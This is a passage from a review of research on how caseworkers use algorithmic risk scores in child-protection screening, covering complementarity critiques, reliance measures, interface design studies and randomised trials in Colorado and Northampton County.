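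Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise four objections to treating complementarity as the main goal:

- Researchers lack a good theory of how it arises.
- They can measure it only after the outcomes are known, so it can't tell a worker what to do in the case at hand.
- It is a relative measure of accuracy. A bad screener and a bad model can achieve it by being slightly less bad together, and an average gain can hide harm to one group.
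- It ignores how large the gain is and what it costs.

They propose treating past complementarity, where a person and a model together did better than either alone, as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. It would sit alongside evidence that the prediction target is valid, staff are well trained and someone monitors the results. They also advise regulators not to require complementarity, because organisations might then focus on that narrow measure and neglect the rest.

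To include costs, Ferrario and colleagues define the net gain as:

net gain = (loss of the better party − loss of the team) − λ × cost

λ is the smallest gain that would justify using one more unit of a resource, such as an hour of staff time. Suppose a person and a model together make 25 errors in 100 referrals, and the better of the two alone makes 27, but working together takes ten extra minutes per referral. The agency then spends about 17 extra hours to avoid two errors. If it is willing to spend up to ten hours per error avoided, λ is 0.1 and the net gain is about 0.3 errors. If it is willing to spend only five, λ is 0.2 and there is a net loss of about 1.3 errors.

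A different criticism concerns what researchers should expect from a team. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare the team with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both recommendations, knows how they relate to outcomes, and always chooses the recommendation that the available evidence favours. The team can do no better than this ideal, and the lower benchmark is the accuracy of the person or the model alone, whichever is higher.

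The screener and the model disagreed on ten of the 100 referrals. For all 100, the floor is 75 correct decisions, and the ceiling is 80 if the two estimates are the only evidence. A team that gets 77 right has gained two correct decisions out of a possible five, or 40 percent. If the ceiling had been 76, training the screeners could have achieved very little, and the agency would have needed better information.

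The same framework separates two reasons a screener might fall short of the ideal decision-maker. A screener who always follows the model when the two disagree relies on it too much, since the ideal decision-maker would follow it in only five of the ten disagreements. Another screener, who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, follows the model about half the time, which is often enough, but often in the wrong cases. Both can expect to get 75 decisions right, so their accuracy alone would not show that they need different help.

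Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use a similar approach to measure how much a model could add to a person's decisions:

added value = R(person's decisions and model's output) − R(person's decisions)

R is the best expected result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. In the two-fact example, a model based on the family's history raises the screener's accuracy from 75 to 100 percent. A model based only on the allegation would also be 75 percent accurate alone, but it would not improve the screener's accuracy.

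In an online experiment, people improved more when the model contained more information that their own decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues also object to judging teams only by how often their decisions turn out to be right, since luck plays a part. Their measure still requires outcome data, so selective labels would make it hard for a hotline to calculate.

### What remains as models improve

A more accurate model is not always a better assistant. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of a model's output alone from its value when combined with what a person knows. Progress on standard benchmarks shows that the first is increasing, but the second is what matters to someone using the model as an assistant.

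In the two-fact example, the original model uses the family's history and is right 75 percent of the time alone, but a screener who knows the allegation could use it to be right every time. Suppose a new model uses the allegation and a rough summary of the history that is correct 80 percent of the time. The new model is always right when the allegation is minor and right 80 percent of the time when it is serious, for an overall accuracy of 90 percent. The screener can't improve on this, because the model already uses the allegation. An agency that chose the new model because it was more accurate alone would therefore lower the team's best possible accuracy from 100 to 90 percent.

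If the new model had the full history as well as the allegation, it would always be right, and complementarity would be impossible. A sensible screener would follow it. Ferrario and colleagues use the case of a perfect AI to show that a person and a machine can work together reliably without complementarity.

Child-protection models are not close to that point. Better algorithms alone would not get them there, because some of what screeners know is never recorded. Software that could question callers might record more of it.

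## Designing what workers see and when they see it

A model can contain information that a screener lacks without improving the screener's decisions. Much depends on what the tool shows, when it shows it, and what happens to workers who disagree with the tool.

### Reliance and agreement

Reliance is how far a worker's decision follows a tool's prediction. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes reliance, which is a choice about what to do, from trust, which is an attitude. A screener may distrust a score and follow it anyway because a manager expects them to.

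Appropriate reliance means following a prediction when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. For yes-or-no advice, let *a* be the share of the advice that is correct, F the share of correct advice that the worker follows, and O the share of wrong advice that the worker overrides. Then:

correct decisions = *a* × F + (1 − *a*) × O

agreement with the tool = *a* × F + (1 − *a*) × (1 − O)

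Overriding wrong advice raises a screener's accuracy but lowers their agreement with the tool, so an agency that tracks only agreement cannot tell whether screeners' overrides are correct. Suppose a tool gives correct advice on 80 of 100 reports, and two screeners each agree with it 80 times. The first overrides only the 20 wrong recommendations and gets all 100 reports right. The second overrides 20 correct recommendations, follows all the wrong ones and gets 60 right.

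A high rate of agreement does not show that workers rely on the tool, because they might have made the same decisions without it. Without seeing the tool's recommendations, the bail judge in Dane County matched about 70 percent of them. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with the help of an AI. The radiologists agreed with the AI about 90 percent of the time, but the AI marked only 11 percent of findings as present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent without looking would have agreed with it 89 percent of the time.

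Researchers measure reliance by comparing decisions made with and without the tool, or before and after a worker sees its output. To judge whether that reliance is appropriate, they also need to know the right answer. This is rarely available at hotlines, particularly when screeners assess a different kind of risk from the one the score predicts.

### Ten ideas for Allegheny's screen

For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami and colleagues discussed ten possible changes to the AFST with 12 of Allegheny's screeners and supervisors. They sketched seven of the ideas and used three mainly to start a discussion, without asking for ratings. Workers took part during their shifts, and some did not have time to discuss every idea.

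| Idea | What it would do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Factors considered and left out | List facts behind the score and relevant facts the model lacks | 6 of 8 found it helpful |
| Factors the worker may have missed | Point these out when worker and score disagree | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Kind of risk | Compare the worker's idea of risk with the model's | Discussion only |
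| Questions and answers | Let workers ask about the score | Discussion only |
| Control over inputs | Let workers add or remove facts and recalculate | All 8 expected it to help |
| Uncertainty curve | Show a range of possible scores | Mixed, and most found the sketch unhelpful |
| Unusual case | Warn that a case is unlike past ones, and say why | Better received than the curve |
| Similar past cases | Show the three closest cases and their outcomes | 6 of 9 found it at least somewhat useful |
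| Feedback on decisions | Show workers how their past cases turned out | 4 of 6 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Measure of decision quality | Compare decisions with later reports and removals | Discussion only |

The researchers did not build working versions, so these responses show what workers wanted but not whether it would have improved their decisions. Experiments have tested several similar ideas, though mostly with members of the public doing simpler tasks.

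### Scores, probabilities and recommendations

A tool can show the probability of removal itself, or a recommendation, instead of a score from 1 to 20. A recommendation depends on a threshold as well as a prediction. If the threshold is a 10 percent chance of harm, families with chances of 11 and 90 percent get the same recommendation. A screener who thinks needless visits do more damage than the designers assumed might want to visit only the family at 90 percent, but could not identify it from the recommendation alone.

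Marking a threshold on the screen can also exaggerate small differences. The radiologists could see how confident the AI was about each finding, and a red triangle appeared at 60 percent or more. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 percent of the findings just below this threshold (55 to 59 percent confidence) and 48 percent of those just above it (60 to 65 percent). Fogliato and colleagues estimate that the triangle itself raised the reporting rate by 24 percentage points in this group, and by 11 points among radiologists who had to record their own view first.

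The choice of threshold may also affect how people respond to a tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges who become less responsive when a tool recommends detention too often. Moving the threshold changed how much the tool affected their decisions, but had little effect on whether those decisions were correct. These results depend on the assumption about how judges respond, so they give designers a reason to test several thresholds but don't show which one to choose.

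Even a clear probability is of little use to someone who does not know what to do about it. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) worked with primary care clinicians to design a tool for choosing antidepressants. Ten clinicians commented on a first version and eight, including four of the original ten, tried a second. The first version showed an invented patient's predicted chances of stopping treatment early and of staying on the same drug for at least three months.

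Clinicians liked the prediction about stopping the drug early, because they could respond to a high risk by arranging a phone call or an earlier appointment. The prediction about staying on the drug suggested no obvious action, except perhaps seeing the patient less often. One clinician worried that a patient rated as stable might be having unreported side effects at home. In the second version, Jacobs and colleagues made the risk of stopping more prominent and listed possible next steps for patients in the top quarter of risk. Clinicians found these steps practical and close to what they already did for patients who worried them.

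### Before or after the worker's own judgement

People who see a number before forming a view tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. A simple precaution is to ask for the worker's own judgement first. Eight of the veterinary radiologists gave their judgement before seeing the AI's output, while the other 11 saw the output together with the X-ray.

| | AI shown at once | Own judgement first |
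|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have protected radiologists from some of the AI's mistakes, but it also made them miss some good advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial answers, which is about 5 percent of the number of times they disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was 94 percent accurate on its own, they were probably too reluctant to change their minds. With so few radiologists, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

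Anchoring was weaker for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 67 percent of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65 percent if they made their own judgement first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings.

Asking for a first judgement is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before accepting its advice. Another is to show the advice only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. But people tended to like and trust the designs less when they performed better with them. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so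 an agency should not expect the same effect on every screener.

Allegheny's screeners have enough information to form a first view by the time they run the AFST. Recording that view before the score appears would be useful even if it did not improve the decision, because the agency could then tally disagreements as Campagner and colleagues propose. To save time, screeners could record their first view for one report in ten.

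The radiologists spent about the same time on each image under both arrangements. But those who judged first found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

### Explanations

Most of the workers Kawakami and colleagues observed knew very little about how the AFST worked, although some had used it for years. The county published technical documents but told screeners little because it feared they might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

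Screeners experimented anyway. They bet on what a score would be, or ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They learned a fair amount this way, but some of their conclusions were wrong. For example, they believed that adding people to a report raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but adding children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason, and such experiences led some workers to think the tool was unreliable.

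These workers wanted different things from explanations of the scores. A supervisor in the design study said there would be good reason to override a score if the main factors behind it were irrelevant to the case. A screener wanted to see only factors that workers would not normally consider. Others wanted explanations to help them justify their decisions to colleagues.

Experiments have been less encouraging about explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people worked on three sets of problems with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

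A recent experiment shows that explanations can raise accuracy without helping people recognise bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced. All saw an AI's overall verdict, which was correct for 75 percent of the cars. Some also saw explanations, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw both.

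| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fuller display made more correct decisions because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They were barely better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct advice 12.8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 11.6 points for people with the simpler display. Following every recommendation would have made 75 percent of decisions correct, more than either group achieved.

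Participants were also more likely to follow the AI's advice when the two separate verdicts matched, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was correct 75 percent of the time whether the verdicts matched or not. A screener might make the same mistake of treating agreement as evidence if two parts of a display drew on the same county records.

Explanations may also distract people from what they alone know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people screened job applicants with a language model's help. For half of the applicants, they could see a rating of personality fit that the model did not have. Showing people the model's reasoning increased their trust but led them to use this rating less. Participants had recorded their own decision before seeing the advice, so judging first does not seem enough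 to prevent the problem.

Despite these results, Allegheny's workers may still have been right to ask for explanations. They often wanted a way to check the AI's answer, whereas many explanations in experiments are arguments for it. One screener, shown a sketch that included a mother's fourth referral, immediately asked what was in the report. The referral might have been the fourth call about the same incident, or the result of neighbours retaliating against each other. A link to the earlier reports would let the screener find out.

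*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that an explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people useful information they have not already used. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations said they were more willing to rely on the AI, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they were less willing. These correlations were weak, and people who were already sceptical may have checked the evidence more.

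Clinicians had little time during appointments to read any explanation of a prediction. The first version of the antidepressant tool had a chart showing which items in the patient's records had contributed most to each prediction. One clinician said that the items felt "a little random", and others did not see how the chart would change their treatment. An American primary care appointment averages about 20 minutes, and clinicians needed that time to talk to the patient. They preferred to decide once whether to trust the tool, based on clinical trials and their colleagues' experience. The researchers therefore replaced the chart with a link to information about how they had validated the model.

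However, a trial can show only that a tool works well on average, and clinicians still have to decide whether to follow its advice for each patient. When the second version predicted that a seemingly healthy middle-aged patient was likely to stop treatment, they wanted to know why. They were also surprised when it favoured nortriptyline, an older antidepressant they rarely prescribed. Jacobs and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand, focused on how the tool's advice differs from standard guidelines. A hotline tool could similarly show only brief information when the score matches the screener's first view and offer more detail when it does not.

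### Uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the future is uncertain, or because the model has little relevant data. Suppose a tool estimates a 30 percent chance that a child will be removed from their family. If the estimate is based on thousands of similar families, it may be accurate even though nobody can say what will happen to this one. If it is based on only a handful, the true chance could be far from 30 percent.

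Workers in Allegheny saw a sketch that showed uncertainty as a curve over the range of scores. Some said it might help when they were undecided, or prompt them to read the file more closely. But two supervisors would have ignored the curve and used the score at its peak. One screener expected it to be confusing, and another misread it as showing how well founded the earlier reports were.

Workers responded better to a warning that a case was unusual, especially when it gave a reason such as missing information. One screener remembered a low score for a child with serious behavioural health problems, whose treatment in another county was missing from Allegheny's database. With a warning about the missing records, the screener would have known that the score was probably too low. A warning that the report named no perpetrator would not have helped the supervisor who said that anyone reading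 the report could already see this.

Showing uncertainty can make people rely on a tool less without helping them judge when to rely on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no more accurate. In another study, showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. An agency should therefore show uncertainty only where screeners can do something about it, such as ringing the other county.

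### Similar past cases

Showing what happened to similar families can also make a score easier to understand. For their sketch, Kawakami and colleagues used the three real, anonymised cases that matched most closely on the model's inputs. Workers who liked the idea thought it could make decisions more consistent or help them defend a recommendation.

Others objected to comparing families at all. One supervisor asked, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." A screener said that people might assume similar cases always end the same way, which would entrench existing biases. Another doubted that the facts on the screen were the ones that had determined whether a child entered care.

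The supervisor's objection also applies to the score, because a statistical model bases its predictions on what happened in earlier cases. Showing the cases makes this more obvious. Someone who thinks other families are irrelevant has reason to ignore the AFST altogether, and a better display will not change that. The screener's doubt is easier to address. Workers could help define what counts as similar, perhaps by giving more weight to the allegation and less to the number of old reports.

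Three cases are also too few to indicate a family's risk. If similar families have a 30 percent chance of removal, about a third of randomly chosen groups of three would include no removals, and about a fifth would include two or three. Two screeners assessing equally risky families could get opposite impressions. Telling them that 30 of the 100 closest cases ended in removal would be more accurate, though less vivid.

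### Facts the model lacks

Screeners can add to what a score provides only if they know roughly what it already takes into account. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested whether telling people what a model leaves out would help. They asked 664 people to estimate house prices using eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model lacked three of the facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and the quality of materials and finish. One group got no reminder of this, another got one reminder at the start, and a third got one with every house.

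When reminders appeared with every house, experienced house-hunters, who otherwise tended to ignore the model, used its prediction together with the missing facts. But this did not make their estimates significantly more accurate. In every group, people's estimates were already closer to the true price than the model's, by about $18,000 on average. Participants with less experience did worse if they got only the initial reminder, perhaps because it encouraged them to adjust the prediction without knowing by how much.

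Holstein and colleagues point out that even people without reminders learned to use the two most informative missing facts. These participants had only eight facts to consider, and they saw the true price after each of 12 practice houses. Screeners have hundreds of facts and no quick way to learn the right answer, so reminders might help them more. Screeners would also have less opportunity to learn how much to adjust a score.

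People who see a prediction do not necessarily use the other information in front of them. In an experiment on spotting faked videos, Guo and colleagues found that the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the useful information available, while people's decisions contained about 15 percent without the predictions and only about 30 percent with them. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, by contrast, participants often overrode recommendations about engineers and were usually right to do so. Unlike Allegheny's screeners, they knew exactly which facts the algorithm used.

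All eight Allegheny workers who saw a sketch of adjustable inputs wanted the feature. They could have used it to remove a dead relative from the calculation, or a father's prison sentence from ten years ago if he had since turned his life around. Two screeners worried at first about making biased changes or not knowing enough to make good ones. Workers suggested showing supervisors the original score, the adjusted score and a written reason for the change.

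The adjusted score could be misleading, however. If a screener deletes the father's prison sentence, the model estimates the risk for a family in which he never went to prison, which may differ from the risk for a family in which he did and then reformed. A screener could also keep deleting facts until the score matched a decision they had already made. It would be safer to use the feature to find out what drives a score than to produce a new score for the record.

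Adjustable inputs suit the antidepressant tool better, because its treatment advice comes from explicit rules that two specialists wrote. If a patient mentions poor concentration, the clinician can select it and see which drugs the rules favour. Clinicians liked this feature, which let them include symptoms and preferences missing from the patient's records. Nobody has tested whether it leads to better prescriptions.

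### Feedback on past decisions

Allegheny's workers rarely learned whether they had used the AFST well. Some wanted feedback to help them learn from mistakes or notice their own biases, and one screener imagined a friendly competition with colleagues. A supervisor hoped any new feedback would include successes, since the feedback staff already received was mostly negative.

Other workers did not want this feedback. One supervisor said there were too many new reports to worry about what happened to old ones. A screener sometimes looked up past cases out of curiosity but did not think their outcomes should affect later decisions, because so much else influenced those outcomes. Both feared that managers would use the figures against staff, even though the researchers had asked workers to imagine that nobody else would see the feedback.

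Feedback based on removals could also mislead screeners. One screener said that the purpose of an investigation is usually to help a family avoid removal, so a removal does not show that it was right to investigate. Sometimes removal is the best outcome for a child in serious danger. The screener would have counted it as a success if a child got services, or if a family came back for help after an agency closed its case.

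Screeners also suggested showing how often supervisors agreed with each recommendation. This information is available immediately for every report, including those the county closes. It would not measure accuracy, because supervisors can be wrong, but it could show screeners which kinds of case to discuss with their supervisors.

### Rules and pressure around the score

Workers' reliance on a tool also depends on how much extra work it takes to disagree with it. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to write an explanation to close a report with a score of 18 or more, but did not have to explain following the rule. The tool's designers intended this step to encourage reflection, but workers told Kawakami and colleagues that it was tedious and pointless. Some agreed with high scores partly to avoid the work.

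An agency could make agreeing with the tool take as much effort as disagreeing with it. In the experiment described in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), one group of students had to give a brief reason each time they accepted or rejected an AI's suggestion about their writing. A hotline that handles 80 reports a day might not have time for this on every report, but it could ask supervisors for reasons on a random sample, so that they would have to think about some of their agreements too.

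Managers added to the pressure. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode mandatory screen-ins. Workers did not know whether there was an official limit, but they sensed that in some months they had overridden too many. Several said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. One supervisor described cases where staff investigated a minor allegation, with no sign of immediate danger, so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool.

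Caseworkers complained about having to investigate families who seemed to be in no danger, and supervisors could not easily explain the decisions to investigate because caseworkers do not see the score. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if screeners always followed the tool. During the researchers' visit, a supervisor closed a report with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers.

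The county has good reason to look at overrides, since most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. But the number of overrides does not show whether they were mistakes. Managers would learn more by checking whether families had new reports or hospital visits after staff closed their reports against the rule, and by reading a sample of the files. They could also reassure staff that they will not penalise a well-reasoned override, even if it turns out badly.

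The software had a box where workers could question a score or report a problem. They rarely got an answer they found useful, and some replies just explained why the score was right. A few workers stopped using the box. Workers thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they were used to it and partly because they no longer expected their objections to change anything.

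## What happened when workers were given scores

Allegheny's screeners could describe how a score affected their work but could not tell whether it made children safer. Finding out requires comparing families whose workers saw a score with similar families whose workers did not. The most detailed such comparison comes from a county in Colorado.

### The Colorado tool

In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe a randomised trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which is somewhat richer than the national average and 92 percent white. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers review the reports that have arrived since the last meeting. Team members look up records, take notes and discuss each report until they all agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about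 30 percent of children.

Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the Allegheny tool's developers, built the Colorado tool with colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand. Like the Allegheny tool, it predicts removal from home within two years and gives scores from 1 to 20. The developers trained it on about 500,000 records of children reported in the trial county and other Colorado counties between 2010 and 2014. Its AUC is 76 percent. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child welfare.

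The model does not use the current allegation, because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers on which it runs. The agency also preferred to leave some information to the workers alone, partly to remind them that their own diligence still mattered. Teams therefore always had information that the model lacked, and they knew what it was. The score could save them work, but it contained almost nothing that they could not have looked up themselves.

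The screen showed a score for every child in the report, with the highest most prominent. A chart gave the chance of removal at each score, which was less than 0.5 percent at 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20, but teams seem to have discussed only the score. Workers did not have to consult the tool, and they were warned in training not to decide by score alone. Under state law, they must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, but they should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it.

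### A lottery between households

Software randomly assigned each household to have scores or not the first time it came up during the trial. Workers who looked up a household in the control group saw no score and carried on as usual. The final sample had 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. Teams wrote down a score for 73 percent of the children who had one, so the trial measured the effect of having access to the tool, which is probably smaller than the effect of looking at the scores.

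A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Children in the sample averaged 2.2 reports each during the trial. If the software had randomly assigned each report separately, with even odds, a family with three reports would have had a seven in eight chance of getting a score at least once, and the control group would have gradually disappeared.

The developers' centre ran the randomisation and made some mistakes. Its software at first overwrote some assignments, and Grimon and Mills excluded the 238 children affected. A correction in March 2021 then caused a problem for siblings with no mother listed. The software assigned each sibling separately, with even odds, and if the results conflicted, it put the whole family in the group with scores. Three such siblings therefore had only a one in eight chance of being in the control group. The analysis adjusts for the number of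 siblings in these families, and with that adjustment the two groups looked similar on the recorded characteristics, including earlier hospital visits.

### Fewer hospital visits

The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an untreated condition. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if access to the tool had no effect.

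| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without scores | Difference with scores | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 543 | −69 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 (12%) | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 79 | −34 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 12 | −2 (16%) | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (34%) | 0.142 |

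Grimon and Mills combined the six into a harm index. For each kind of visit *k*, they calculated how far a child was from the control group's average, in standard deviations:

z<sub>k</sub> = (child's visits − control average) / control standard deviation

The index is the average of the six values, rescaled so that it also has a standard deviation of 1 in the control group. Rare events such as a diagnosis of maltreatment therefore count as much as common ones. Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 higher than the others. The share of children with values in the top 1 percent fell from about 15 to 6 per thousand. Teams achieved this without investigating more families.

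The original version of *Better Together?*, dated January 2025, first attracted attention with higher figures: a 29 percent fall in injuries and a drop of 0.06 in the harm index. The February 2026 version revised the fall in injuries to 21 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval for this revised estimate runs from 3 to 65 fewer admissions per thousand children, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

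The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them. Several other ways of combining them gave similar results. The least convincing was a simple count of separate visits, which fell by 13 percent (*p* = 0.100). Since all six outcomes moved in the same direction, access to the tool probably reduced harm, but it is hard to say by how much.

The researchers would have missed this if they had relied on the agency's own records. New reports fell by only 5 percent and removals hardly changed. Neither result was statistically significant. Reports from the police, which investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5 percent, while reports from teachers and other school staff rose by 7.6 percent. Both changes could be due to chance, but they illustrate why a count of new reports is a poor measure of safety.

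The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the group with extreme harm, and they value the public savings at $62,500 per maltreated child, or $1.25 million in total. The total assumes all 20 children would otherwise have been maltreated for the first time. Many had probably been maltreated already, but the tool would pay for itself even if the savings were a quarter as large.

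### Better choices without following the score

Seeing the scores did not lead teams to investigate high-scoring children more often, though that would be the obvious explanation. Their investigation rate was roughly the same at every score, whether or not they could see it. This is partly because the law ties the decision to the new allegation. High-scoring families also often had an open case or a recent investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30 percent had been through an investigation in the past year, so another one might have helped little despite the high risk.

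Teams nevertheless chose different families when they had the tool. Among children whose reports they closed, the harm index was 0.06 lower than in the control group. The agency did not visit any of these children after the initial report, so the difference suggests that teams had become better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6 percent in the control group. Investigators did not normally see the scores, so they had no obvious reason to look harder for injuries in one group.

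With the tool, the share of teams' notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent. Grimon and Mills think that the score freed workers from piecing together a family's history and let them consider the new allegation in light of it. For example, a team that sees a score of 17 knows at once that the history is long, and can spend the next ten minutes on whether the violent boyfriend in the old reports has moved back in. Discussions did not get noticeably shorter, which fits this account.

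The gains were almost entirely in complicated cases, by any of three measures.

| Sign of a complicated case | Share of children | Change in harm index, complicated cases | Change, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Discussion of 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Relevant hospital visit in the past 180 days | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

The tool might have affected the first two measures by changing how long a team talked or what it wrote, but Grimon and Mills found no sign that it made either kind of case more or less common. It could not have affected the third, because the hospital visits came before the child's first report in the trial. The third measure also shows the largest effect, but children who had recently been to hospital had more future visits to prevent.

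It is unclear whether workers needed the score itself or whether any prompt to think about the family's history would have worked as well. In 11 percent of the cases with access, workers tried to see a score but the system could not show one. The children in these cases did no better than the control group, which suggests the score mattered, but there were too few of them to settle the question. A trial could test this by giving some teams a one-line summary of the family's history instead of a score.

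### What the score might have achieved alone

The trial shows augmentation, but it could not test complementarity directly because no group of families had decisions made by the algorithm alone, which would have been illegal. Grimon and Mills estimated how well the algorithm alone might have done, using assumptions that favoured it. They supposed that the agency had investigated the 30 percent of control-group children with the highest scores, then calculated each child's harm index as follows.

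| | Score in the top 30 percent | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team closed the report | Subtract an assumed benefit from a visit | Use the actual outcome |

Suppose a team closed the report on a high-scoring child, who later had a harm index of 1.2. If a visit lowers harm by 0.5, the calculation gives the child an index of 0.7 under the algorithm. The calculation never lowers a child's index below the level that corresponds to no hospital visits. It counts a benefit for every visit the algorithm adds but no harm for the visits the algorithm cancels.

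Even so, average harm was lower for teams with the tool than for the algorithm alone, unless a visit reduced harm by about 1 standard deviation or more. That would be a very large benefit, about twice the difference between children in foster care and other children. But the margin of error was wide enough that the algorithm alone might have done as well or better. The claim in the paper's abstract that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore more confident than this estimate justifies. The assumption about cancelled visits is also generous only if visits do not harm children, because cancelling a harmful investigation would help. Finally, the model in this calculation had no access to the allegation, so a model with more information might do better.

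A second calculation bears on rules like Allegheny's, which send the highest-scoring families for investigation by default. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, the harm index was almost 0.6 above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above average where teams could see the score. A default could have caught some badly harmed children when teams had no tool, but teams with the tool seem to have found most of these children themselves. The difference between the groups was not quite significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.07), and the county's group discussions may have helped.

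### Weak evidence about fairness

In the control group, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children all had higher harm indexes than other children, although the difference for Black children was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Access to the tool seemed to reduce these gaps by 55 to 82 percent, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills later found that they had got it by using a statistical command incorrectly.

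Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the gap was about 2 points. But only 170 of the children were Black, and one of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. When the researchers added hospital records of race, or used the full score from 1 to 20 as they had originally planned, the reduction in the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The trial gives some reassurance that the tool did not make racial gaps much worse, but it was too small to show that the tool closed them.

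People also seem to have limited the algorithm's effect on who was investigated. If the agency had simply investigated the highest-scoring 30 percent, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did on their own. There was no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm to those children.

### Northampton County, where scores changed what families received

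A trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, had a different result. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial randomised whether they received a risk score along with the usual records. With scores, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care and to get services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Scores also led to fewer later referrals for maltreatment, with no evidence that racial gaps widened.

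In Northampton, the tool worked largely as expected, and supervisors did more for families with high scores. The results in Colorado differed most likely because the scores informed different decisions. Colorado teams had to decide whether a new allegation justified a visit, and a score that summarised the past could not settle that. Investigators also had no access to the tool, so it could have little influence on services or placements. A supervisor deciding how closely to watch a case is freer to respond to a family's long-term prospects, because that decision depends less on the latest allegation.

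The two agencies also differ in who decides. Colorado's teams discuss each report and must agree, whereas in Northampton the score went to supervisors. Group discussion gives workers more chances to raise facts that outweigh a score. Neither trial varied these arrangements, so both explanations are conjectures.

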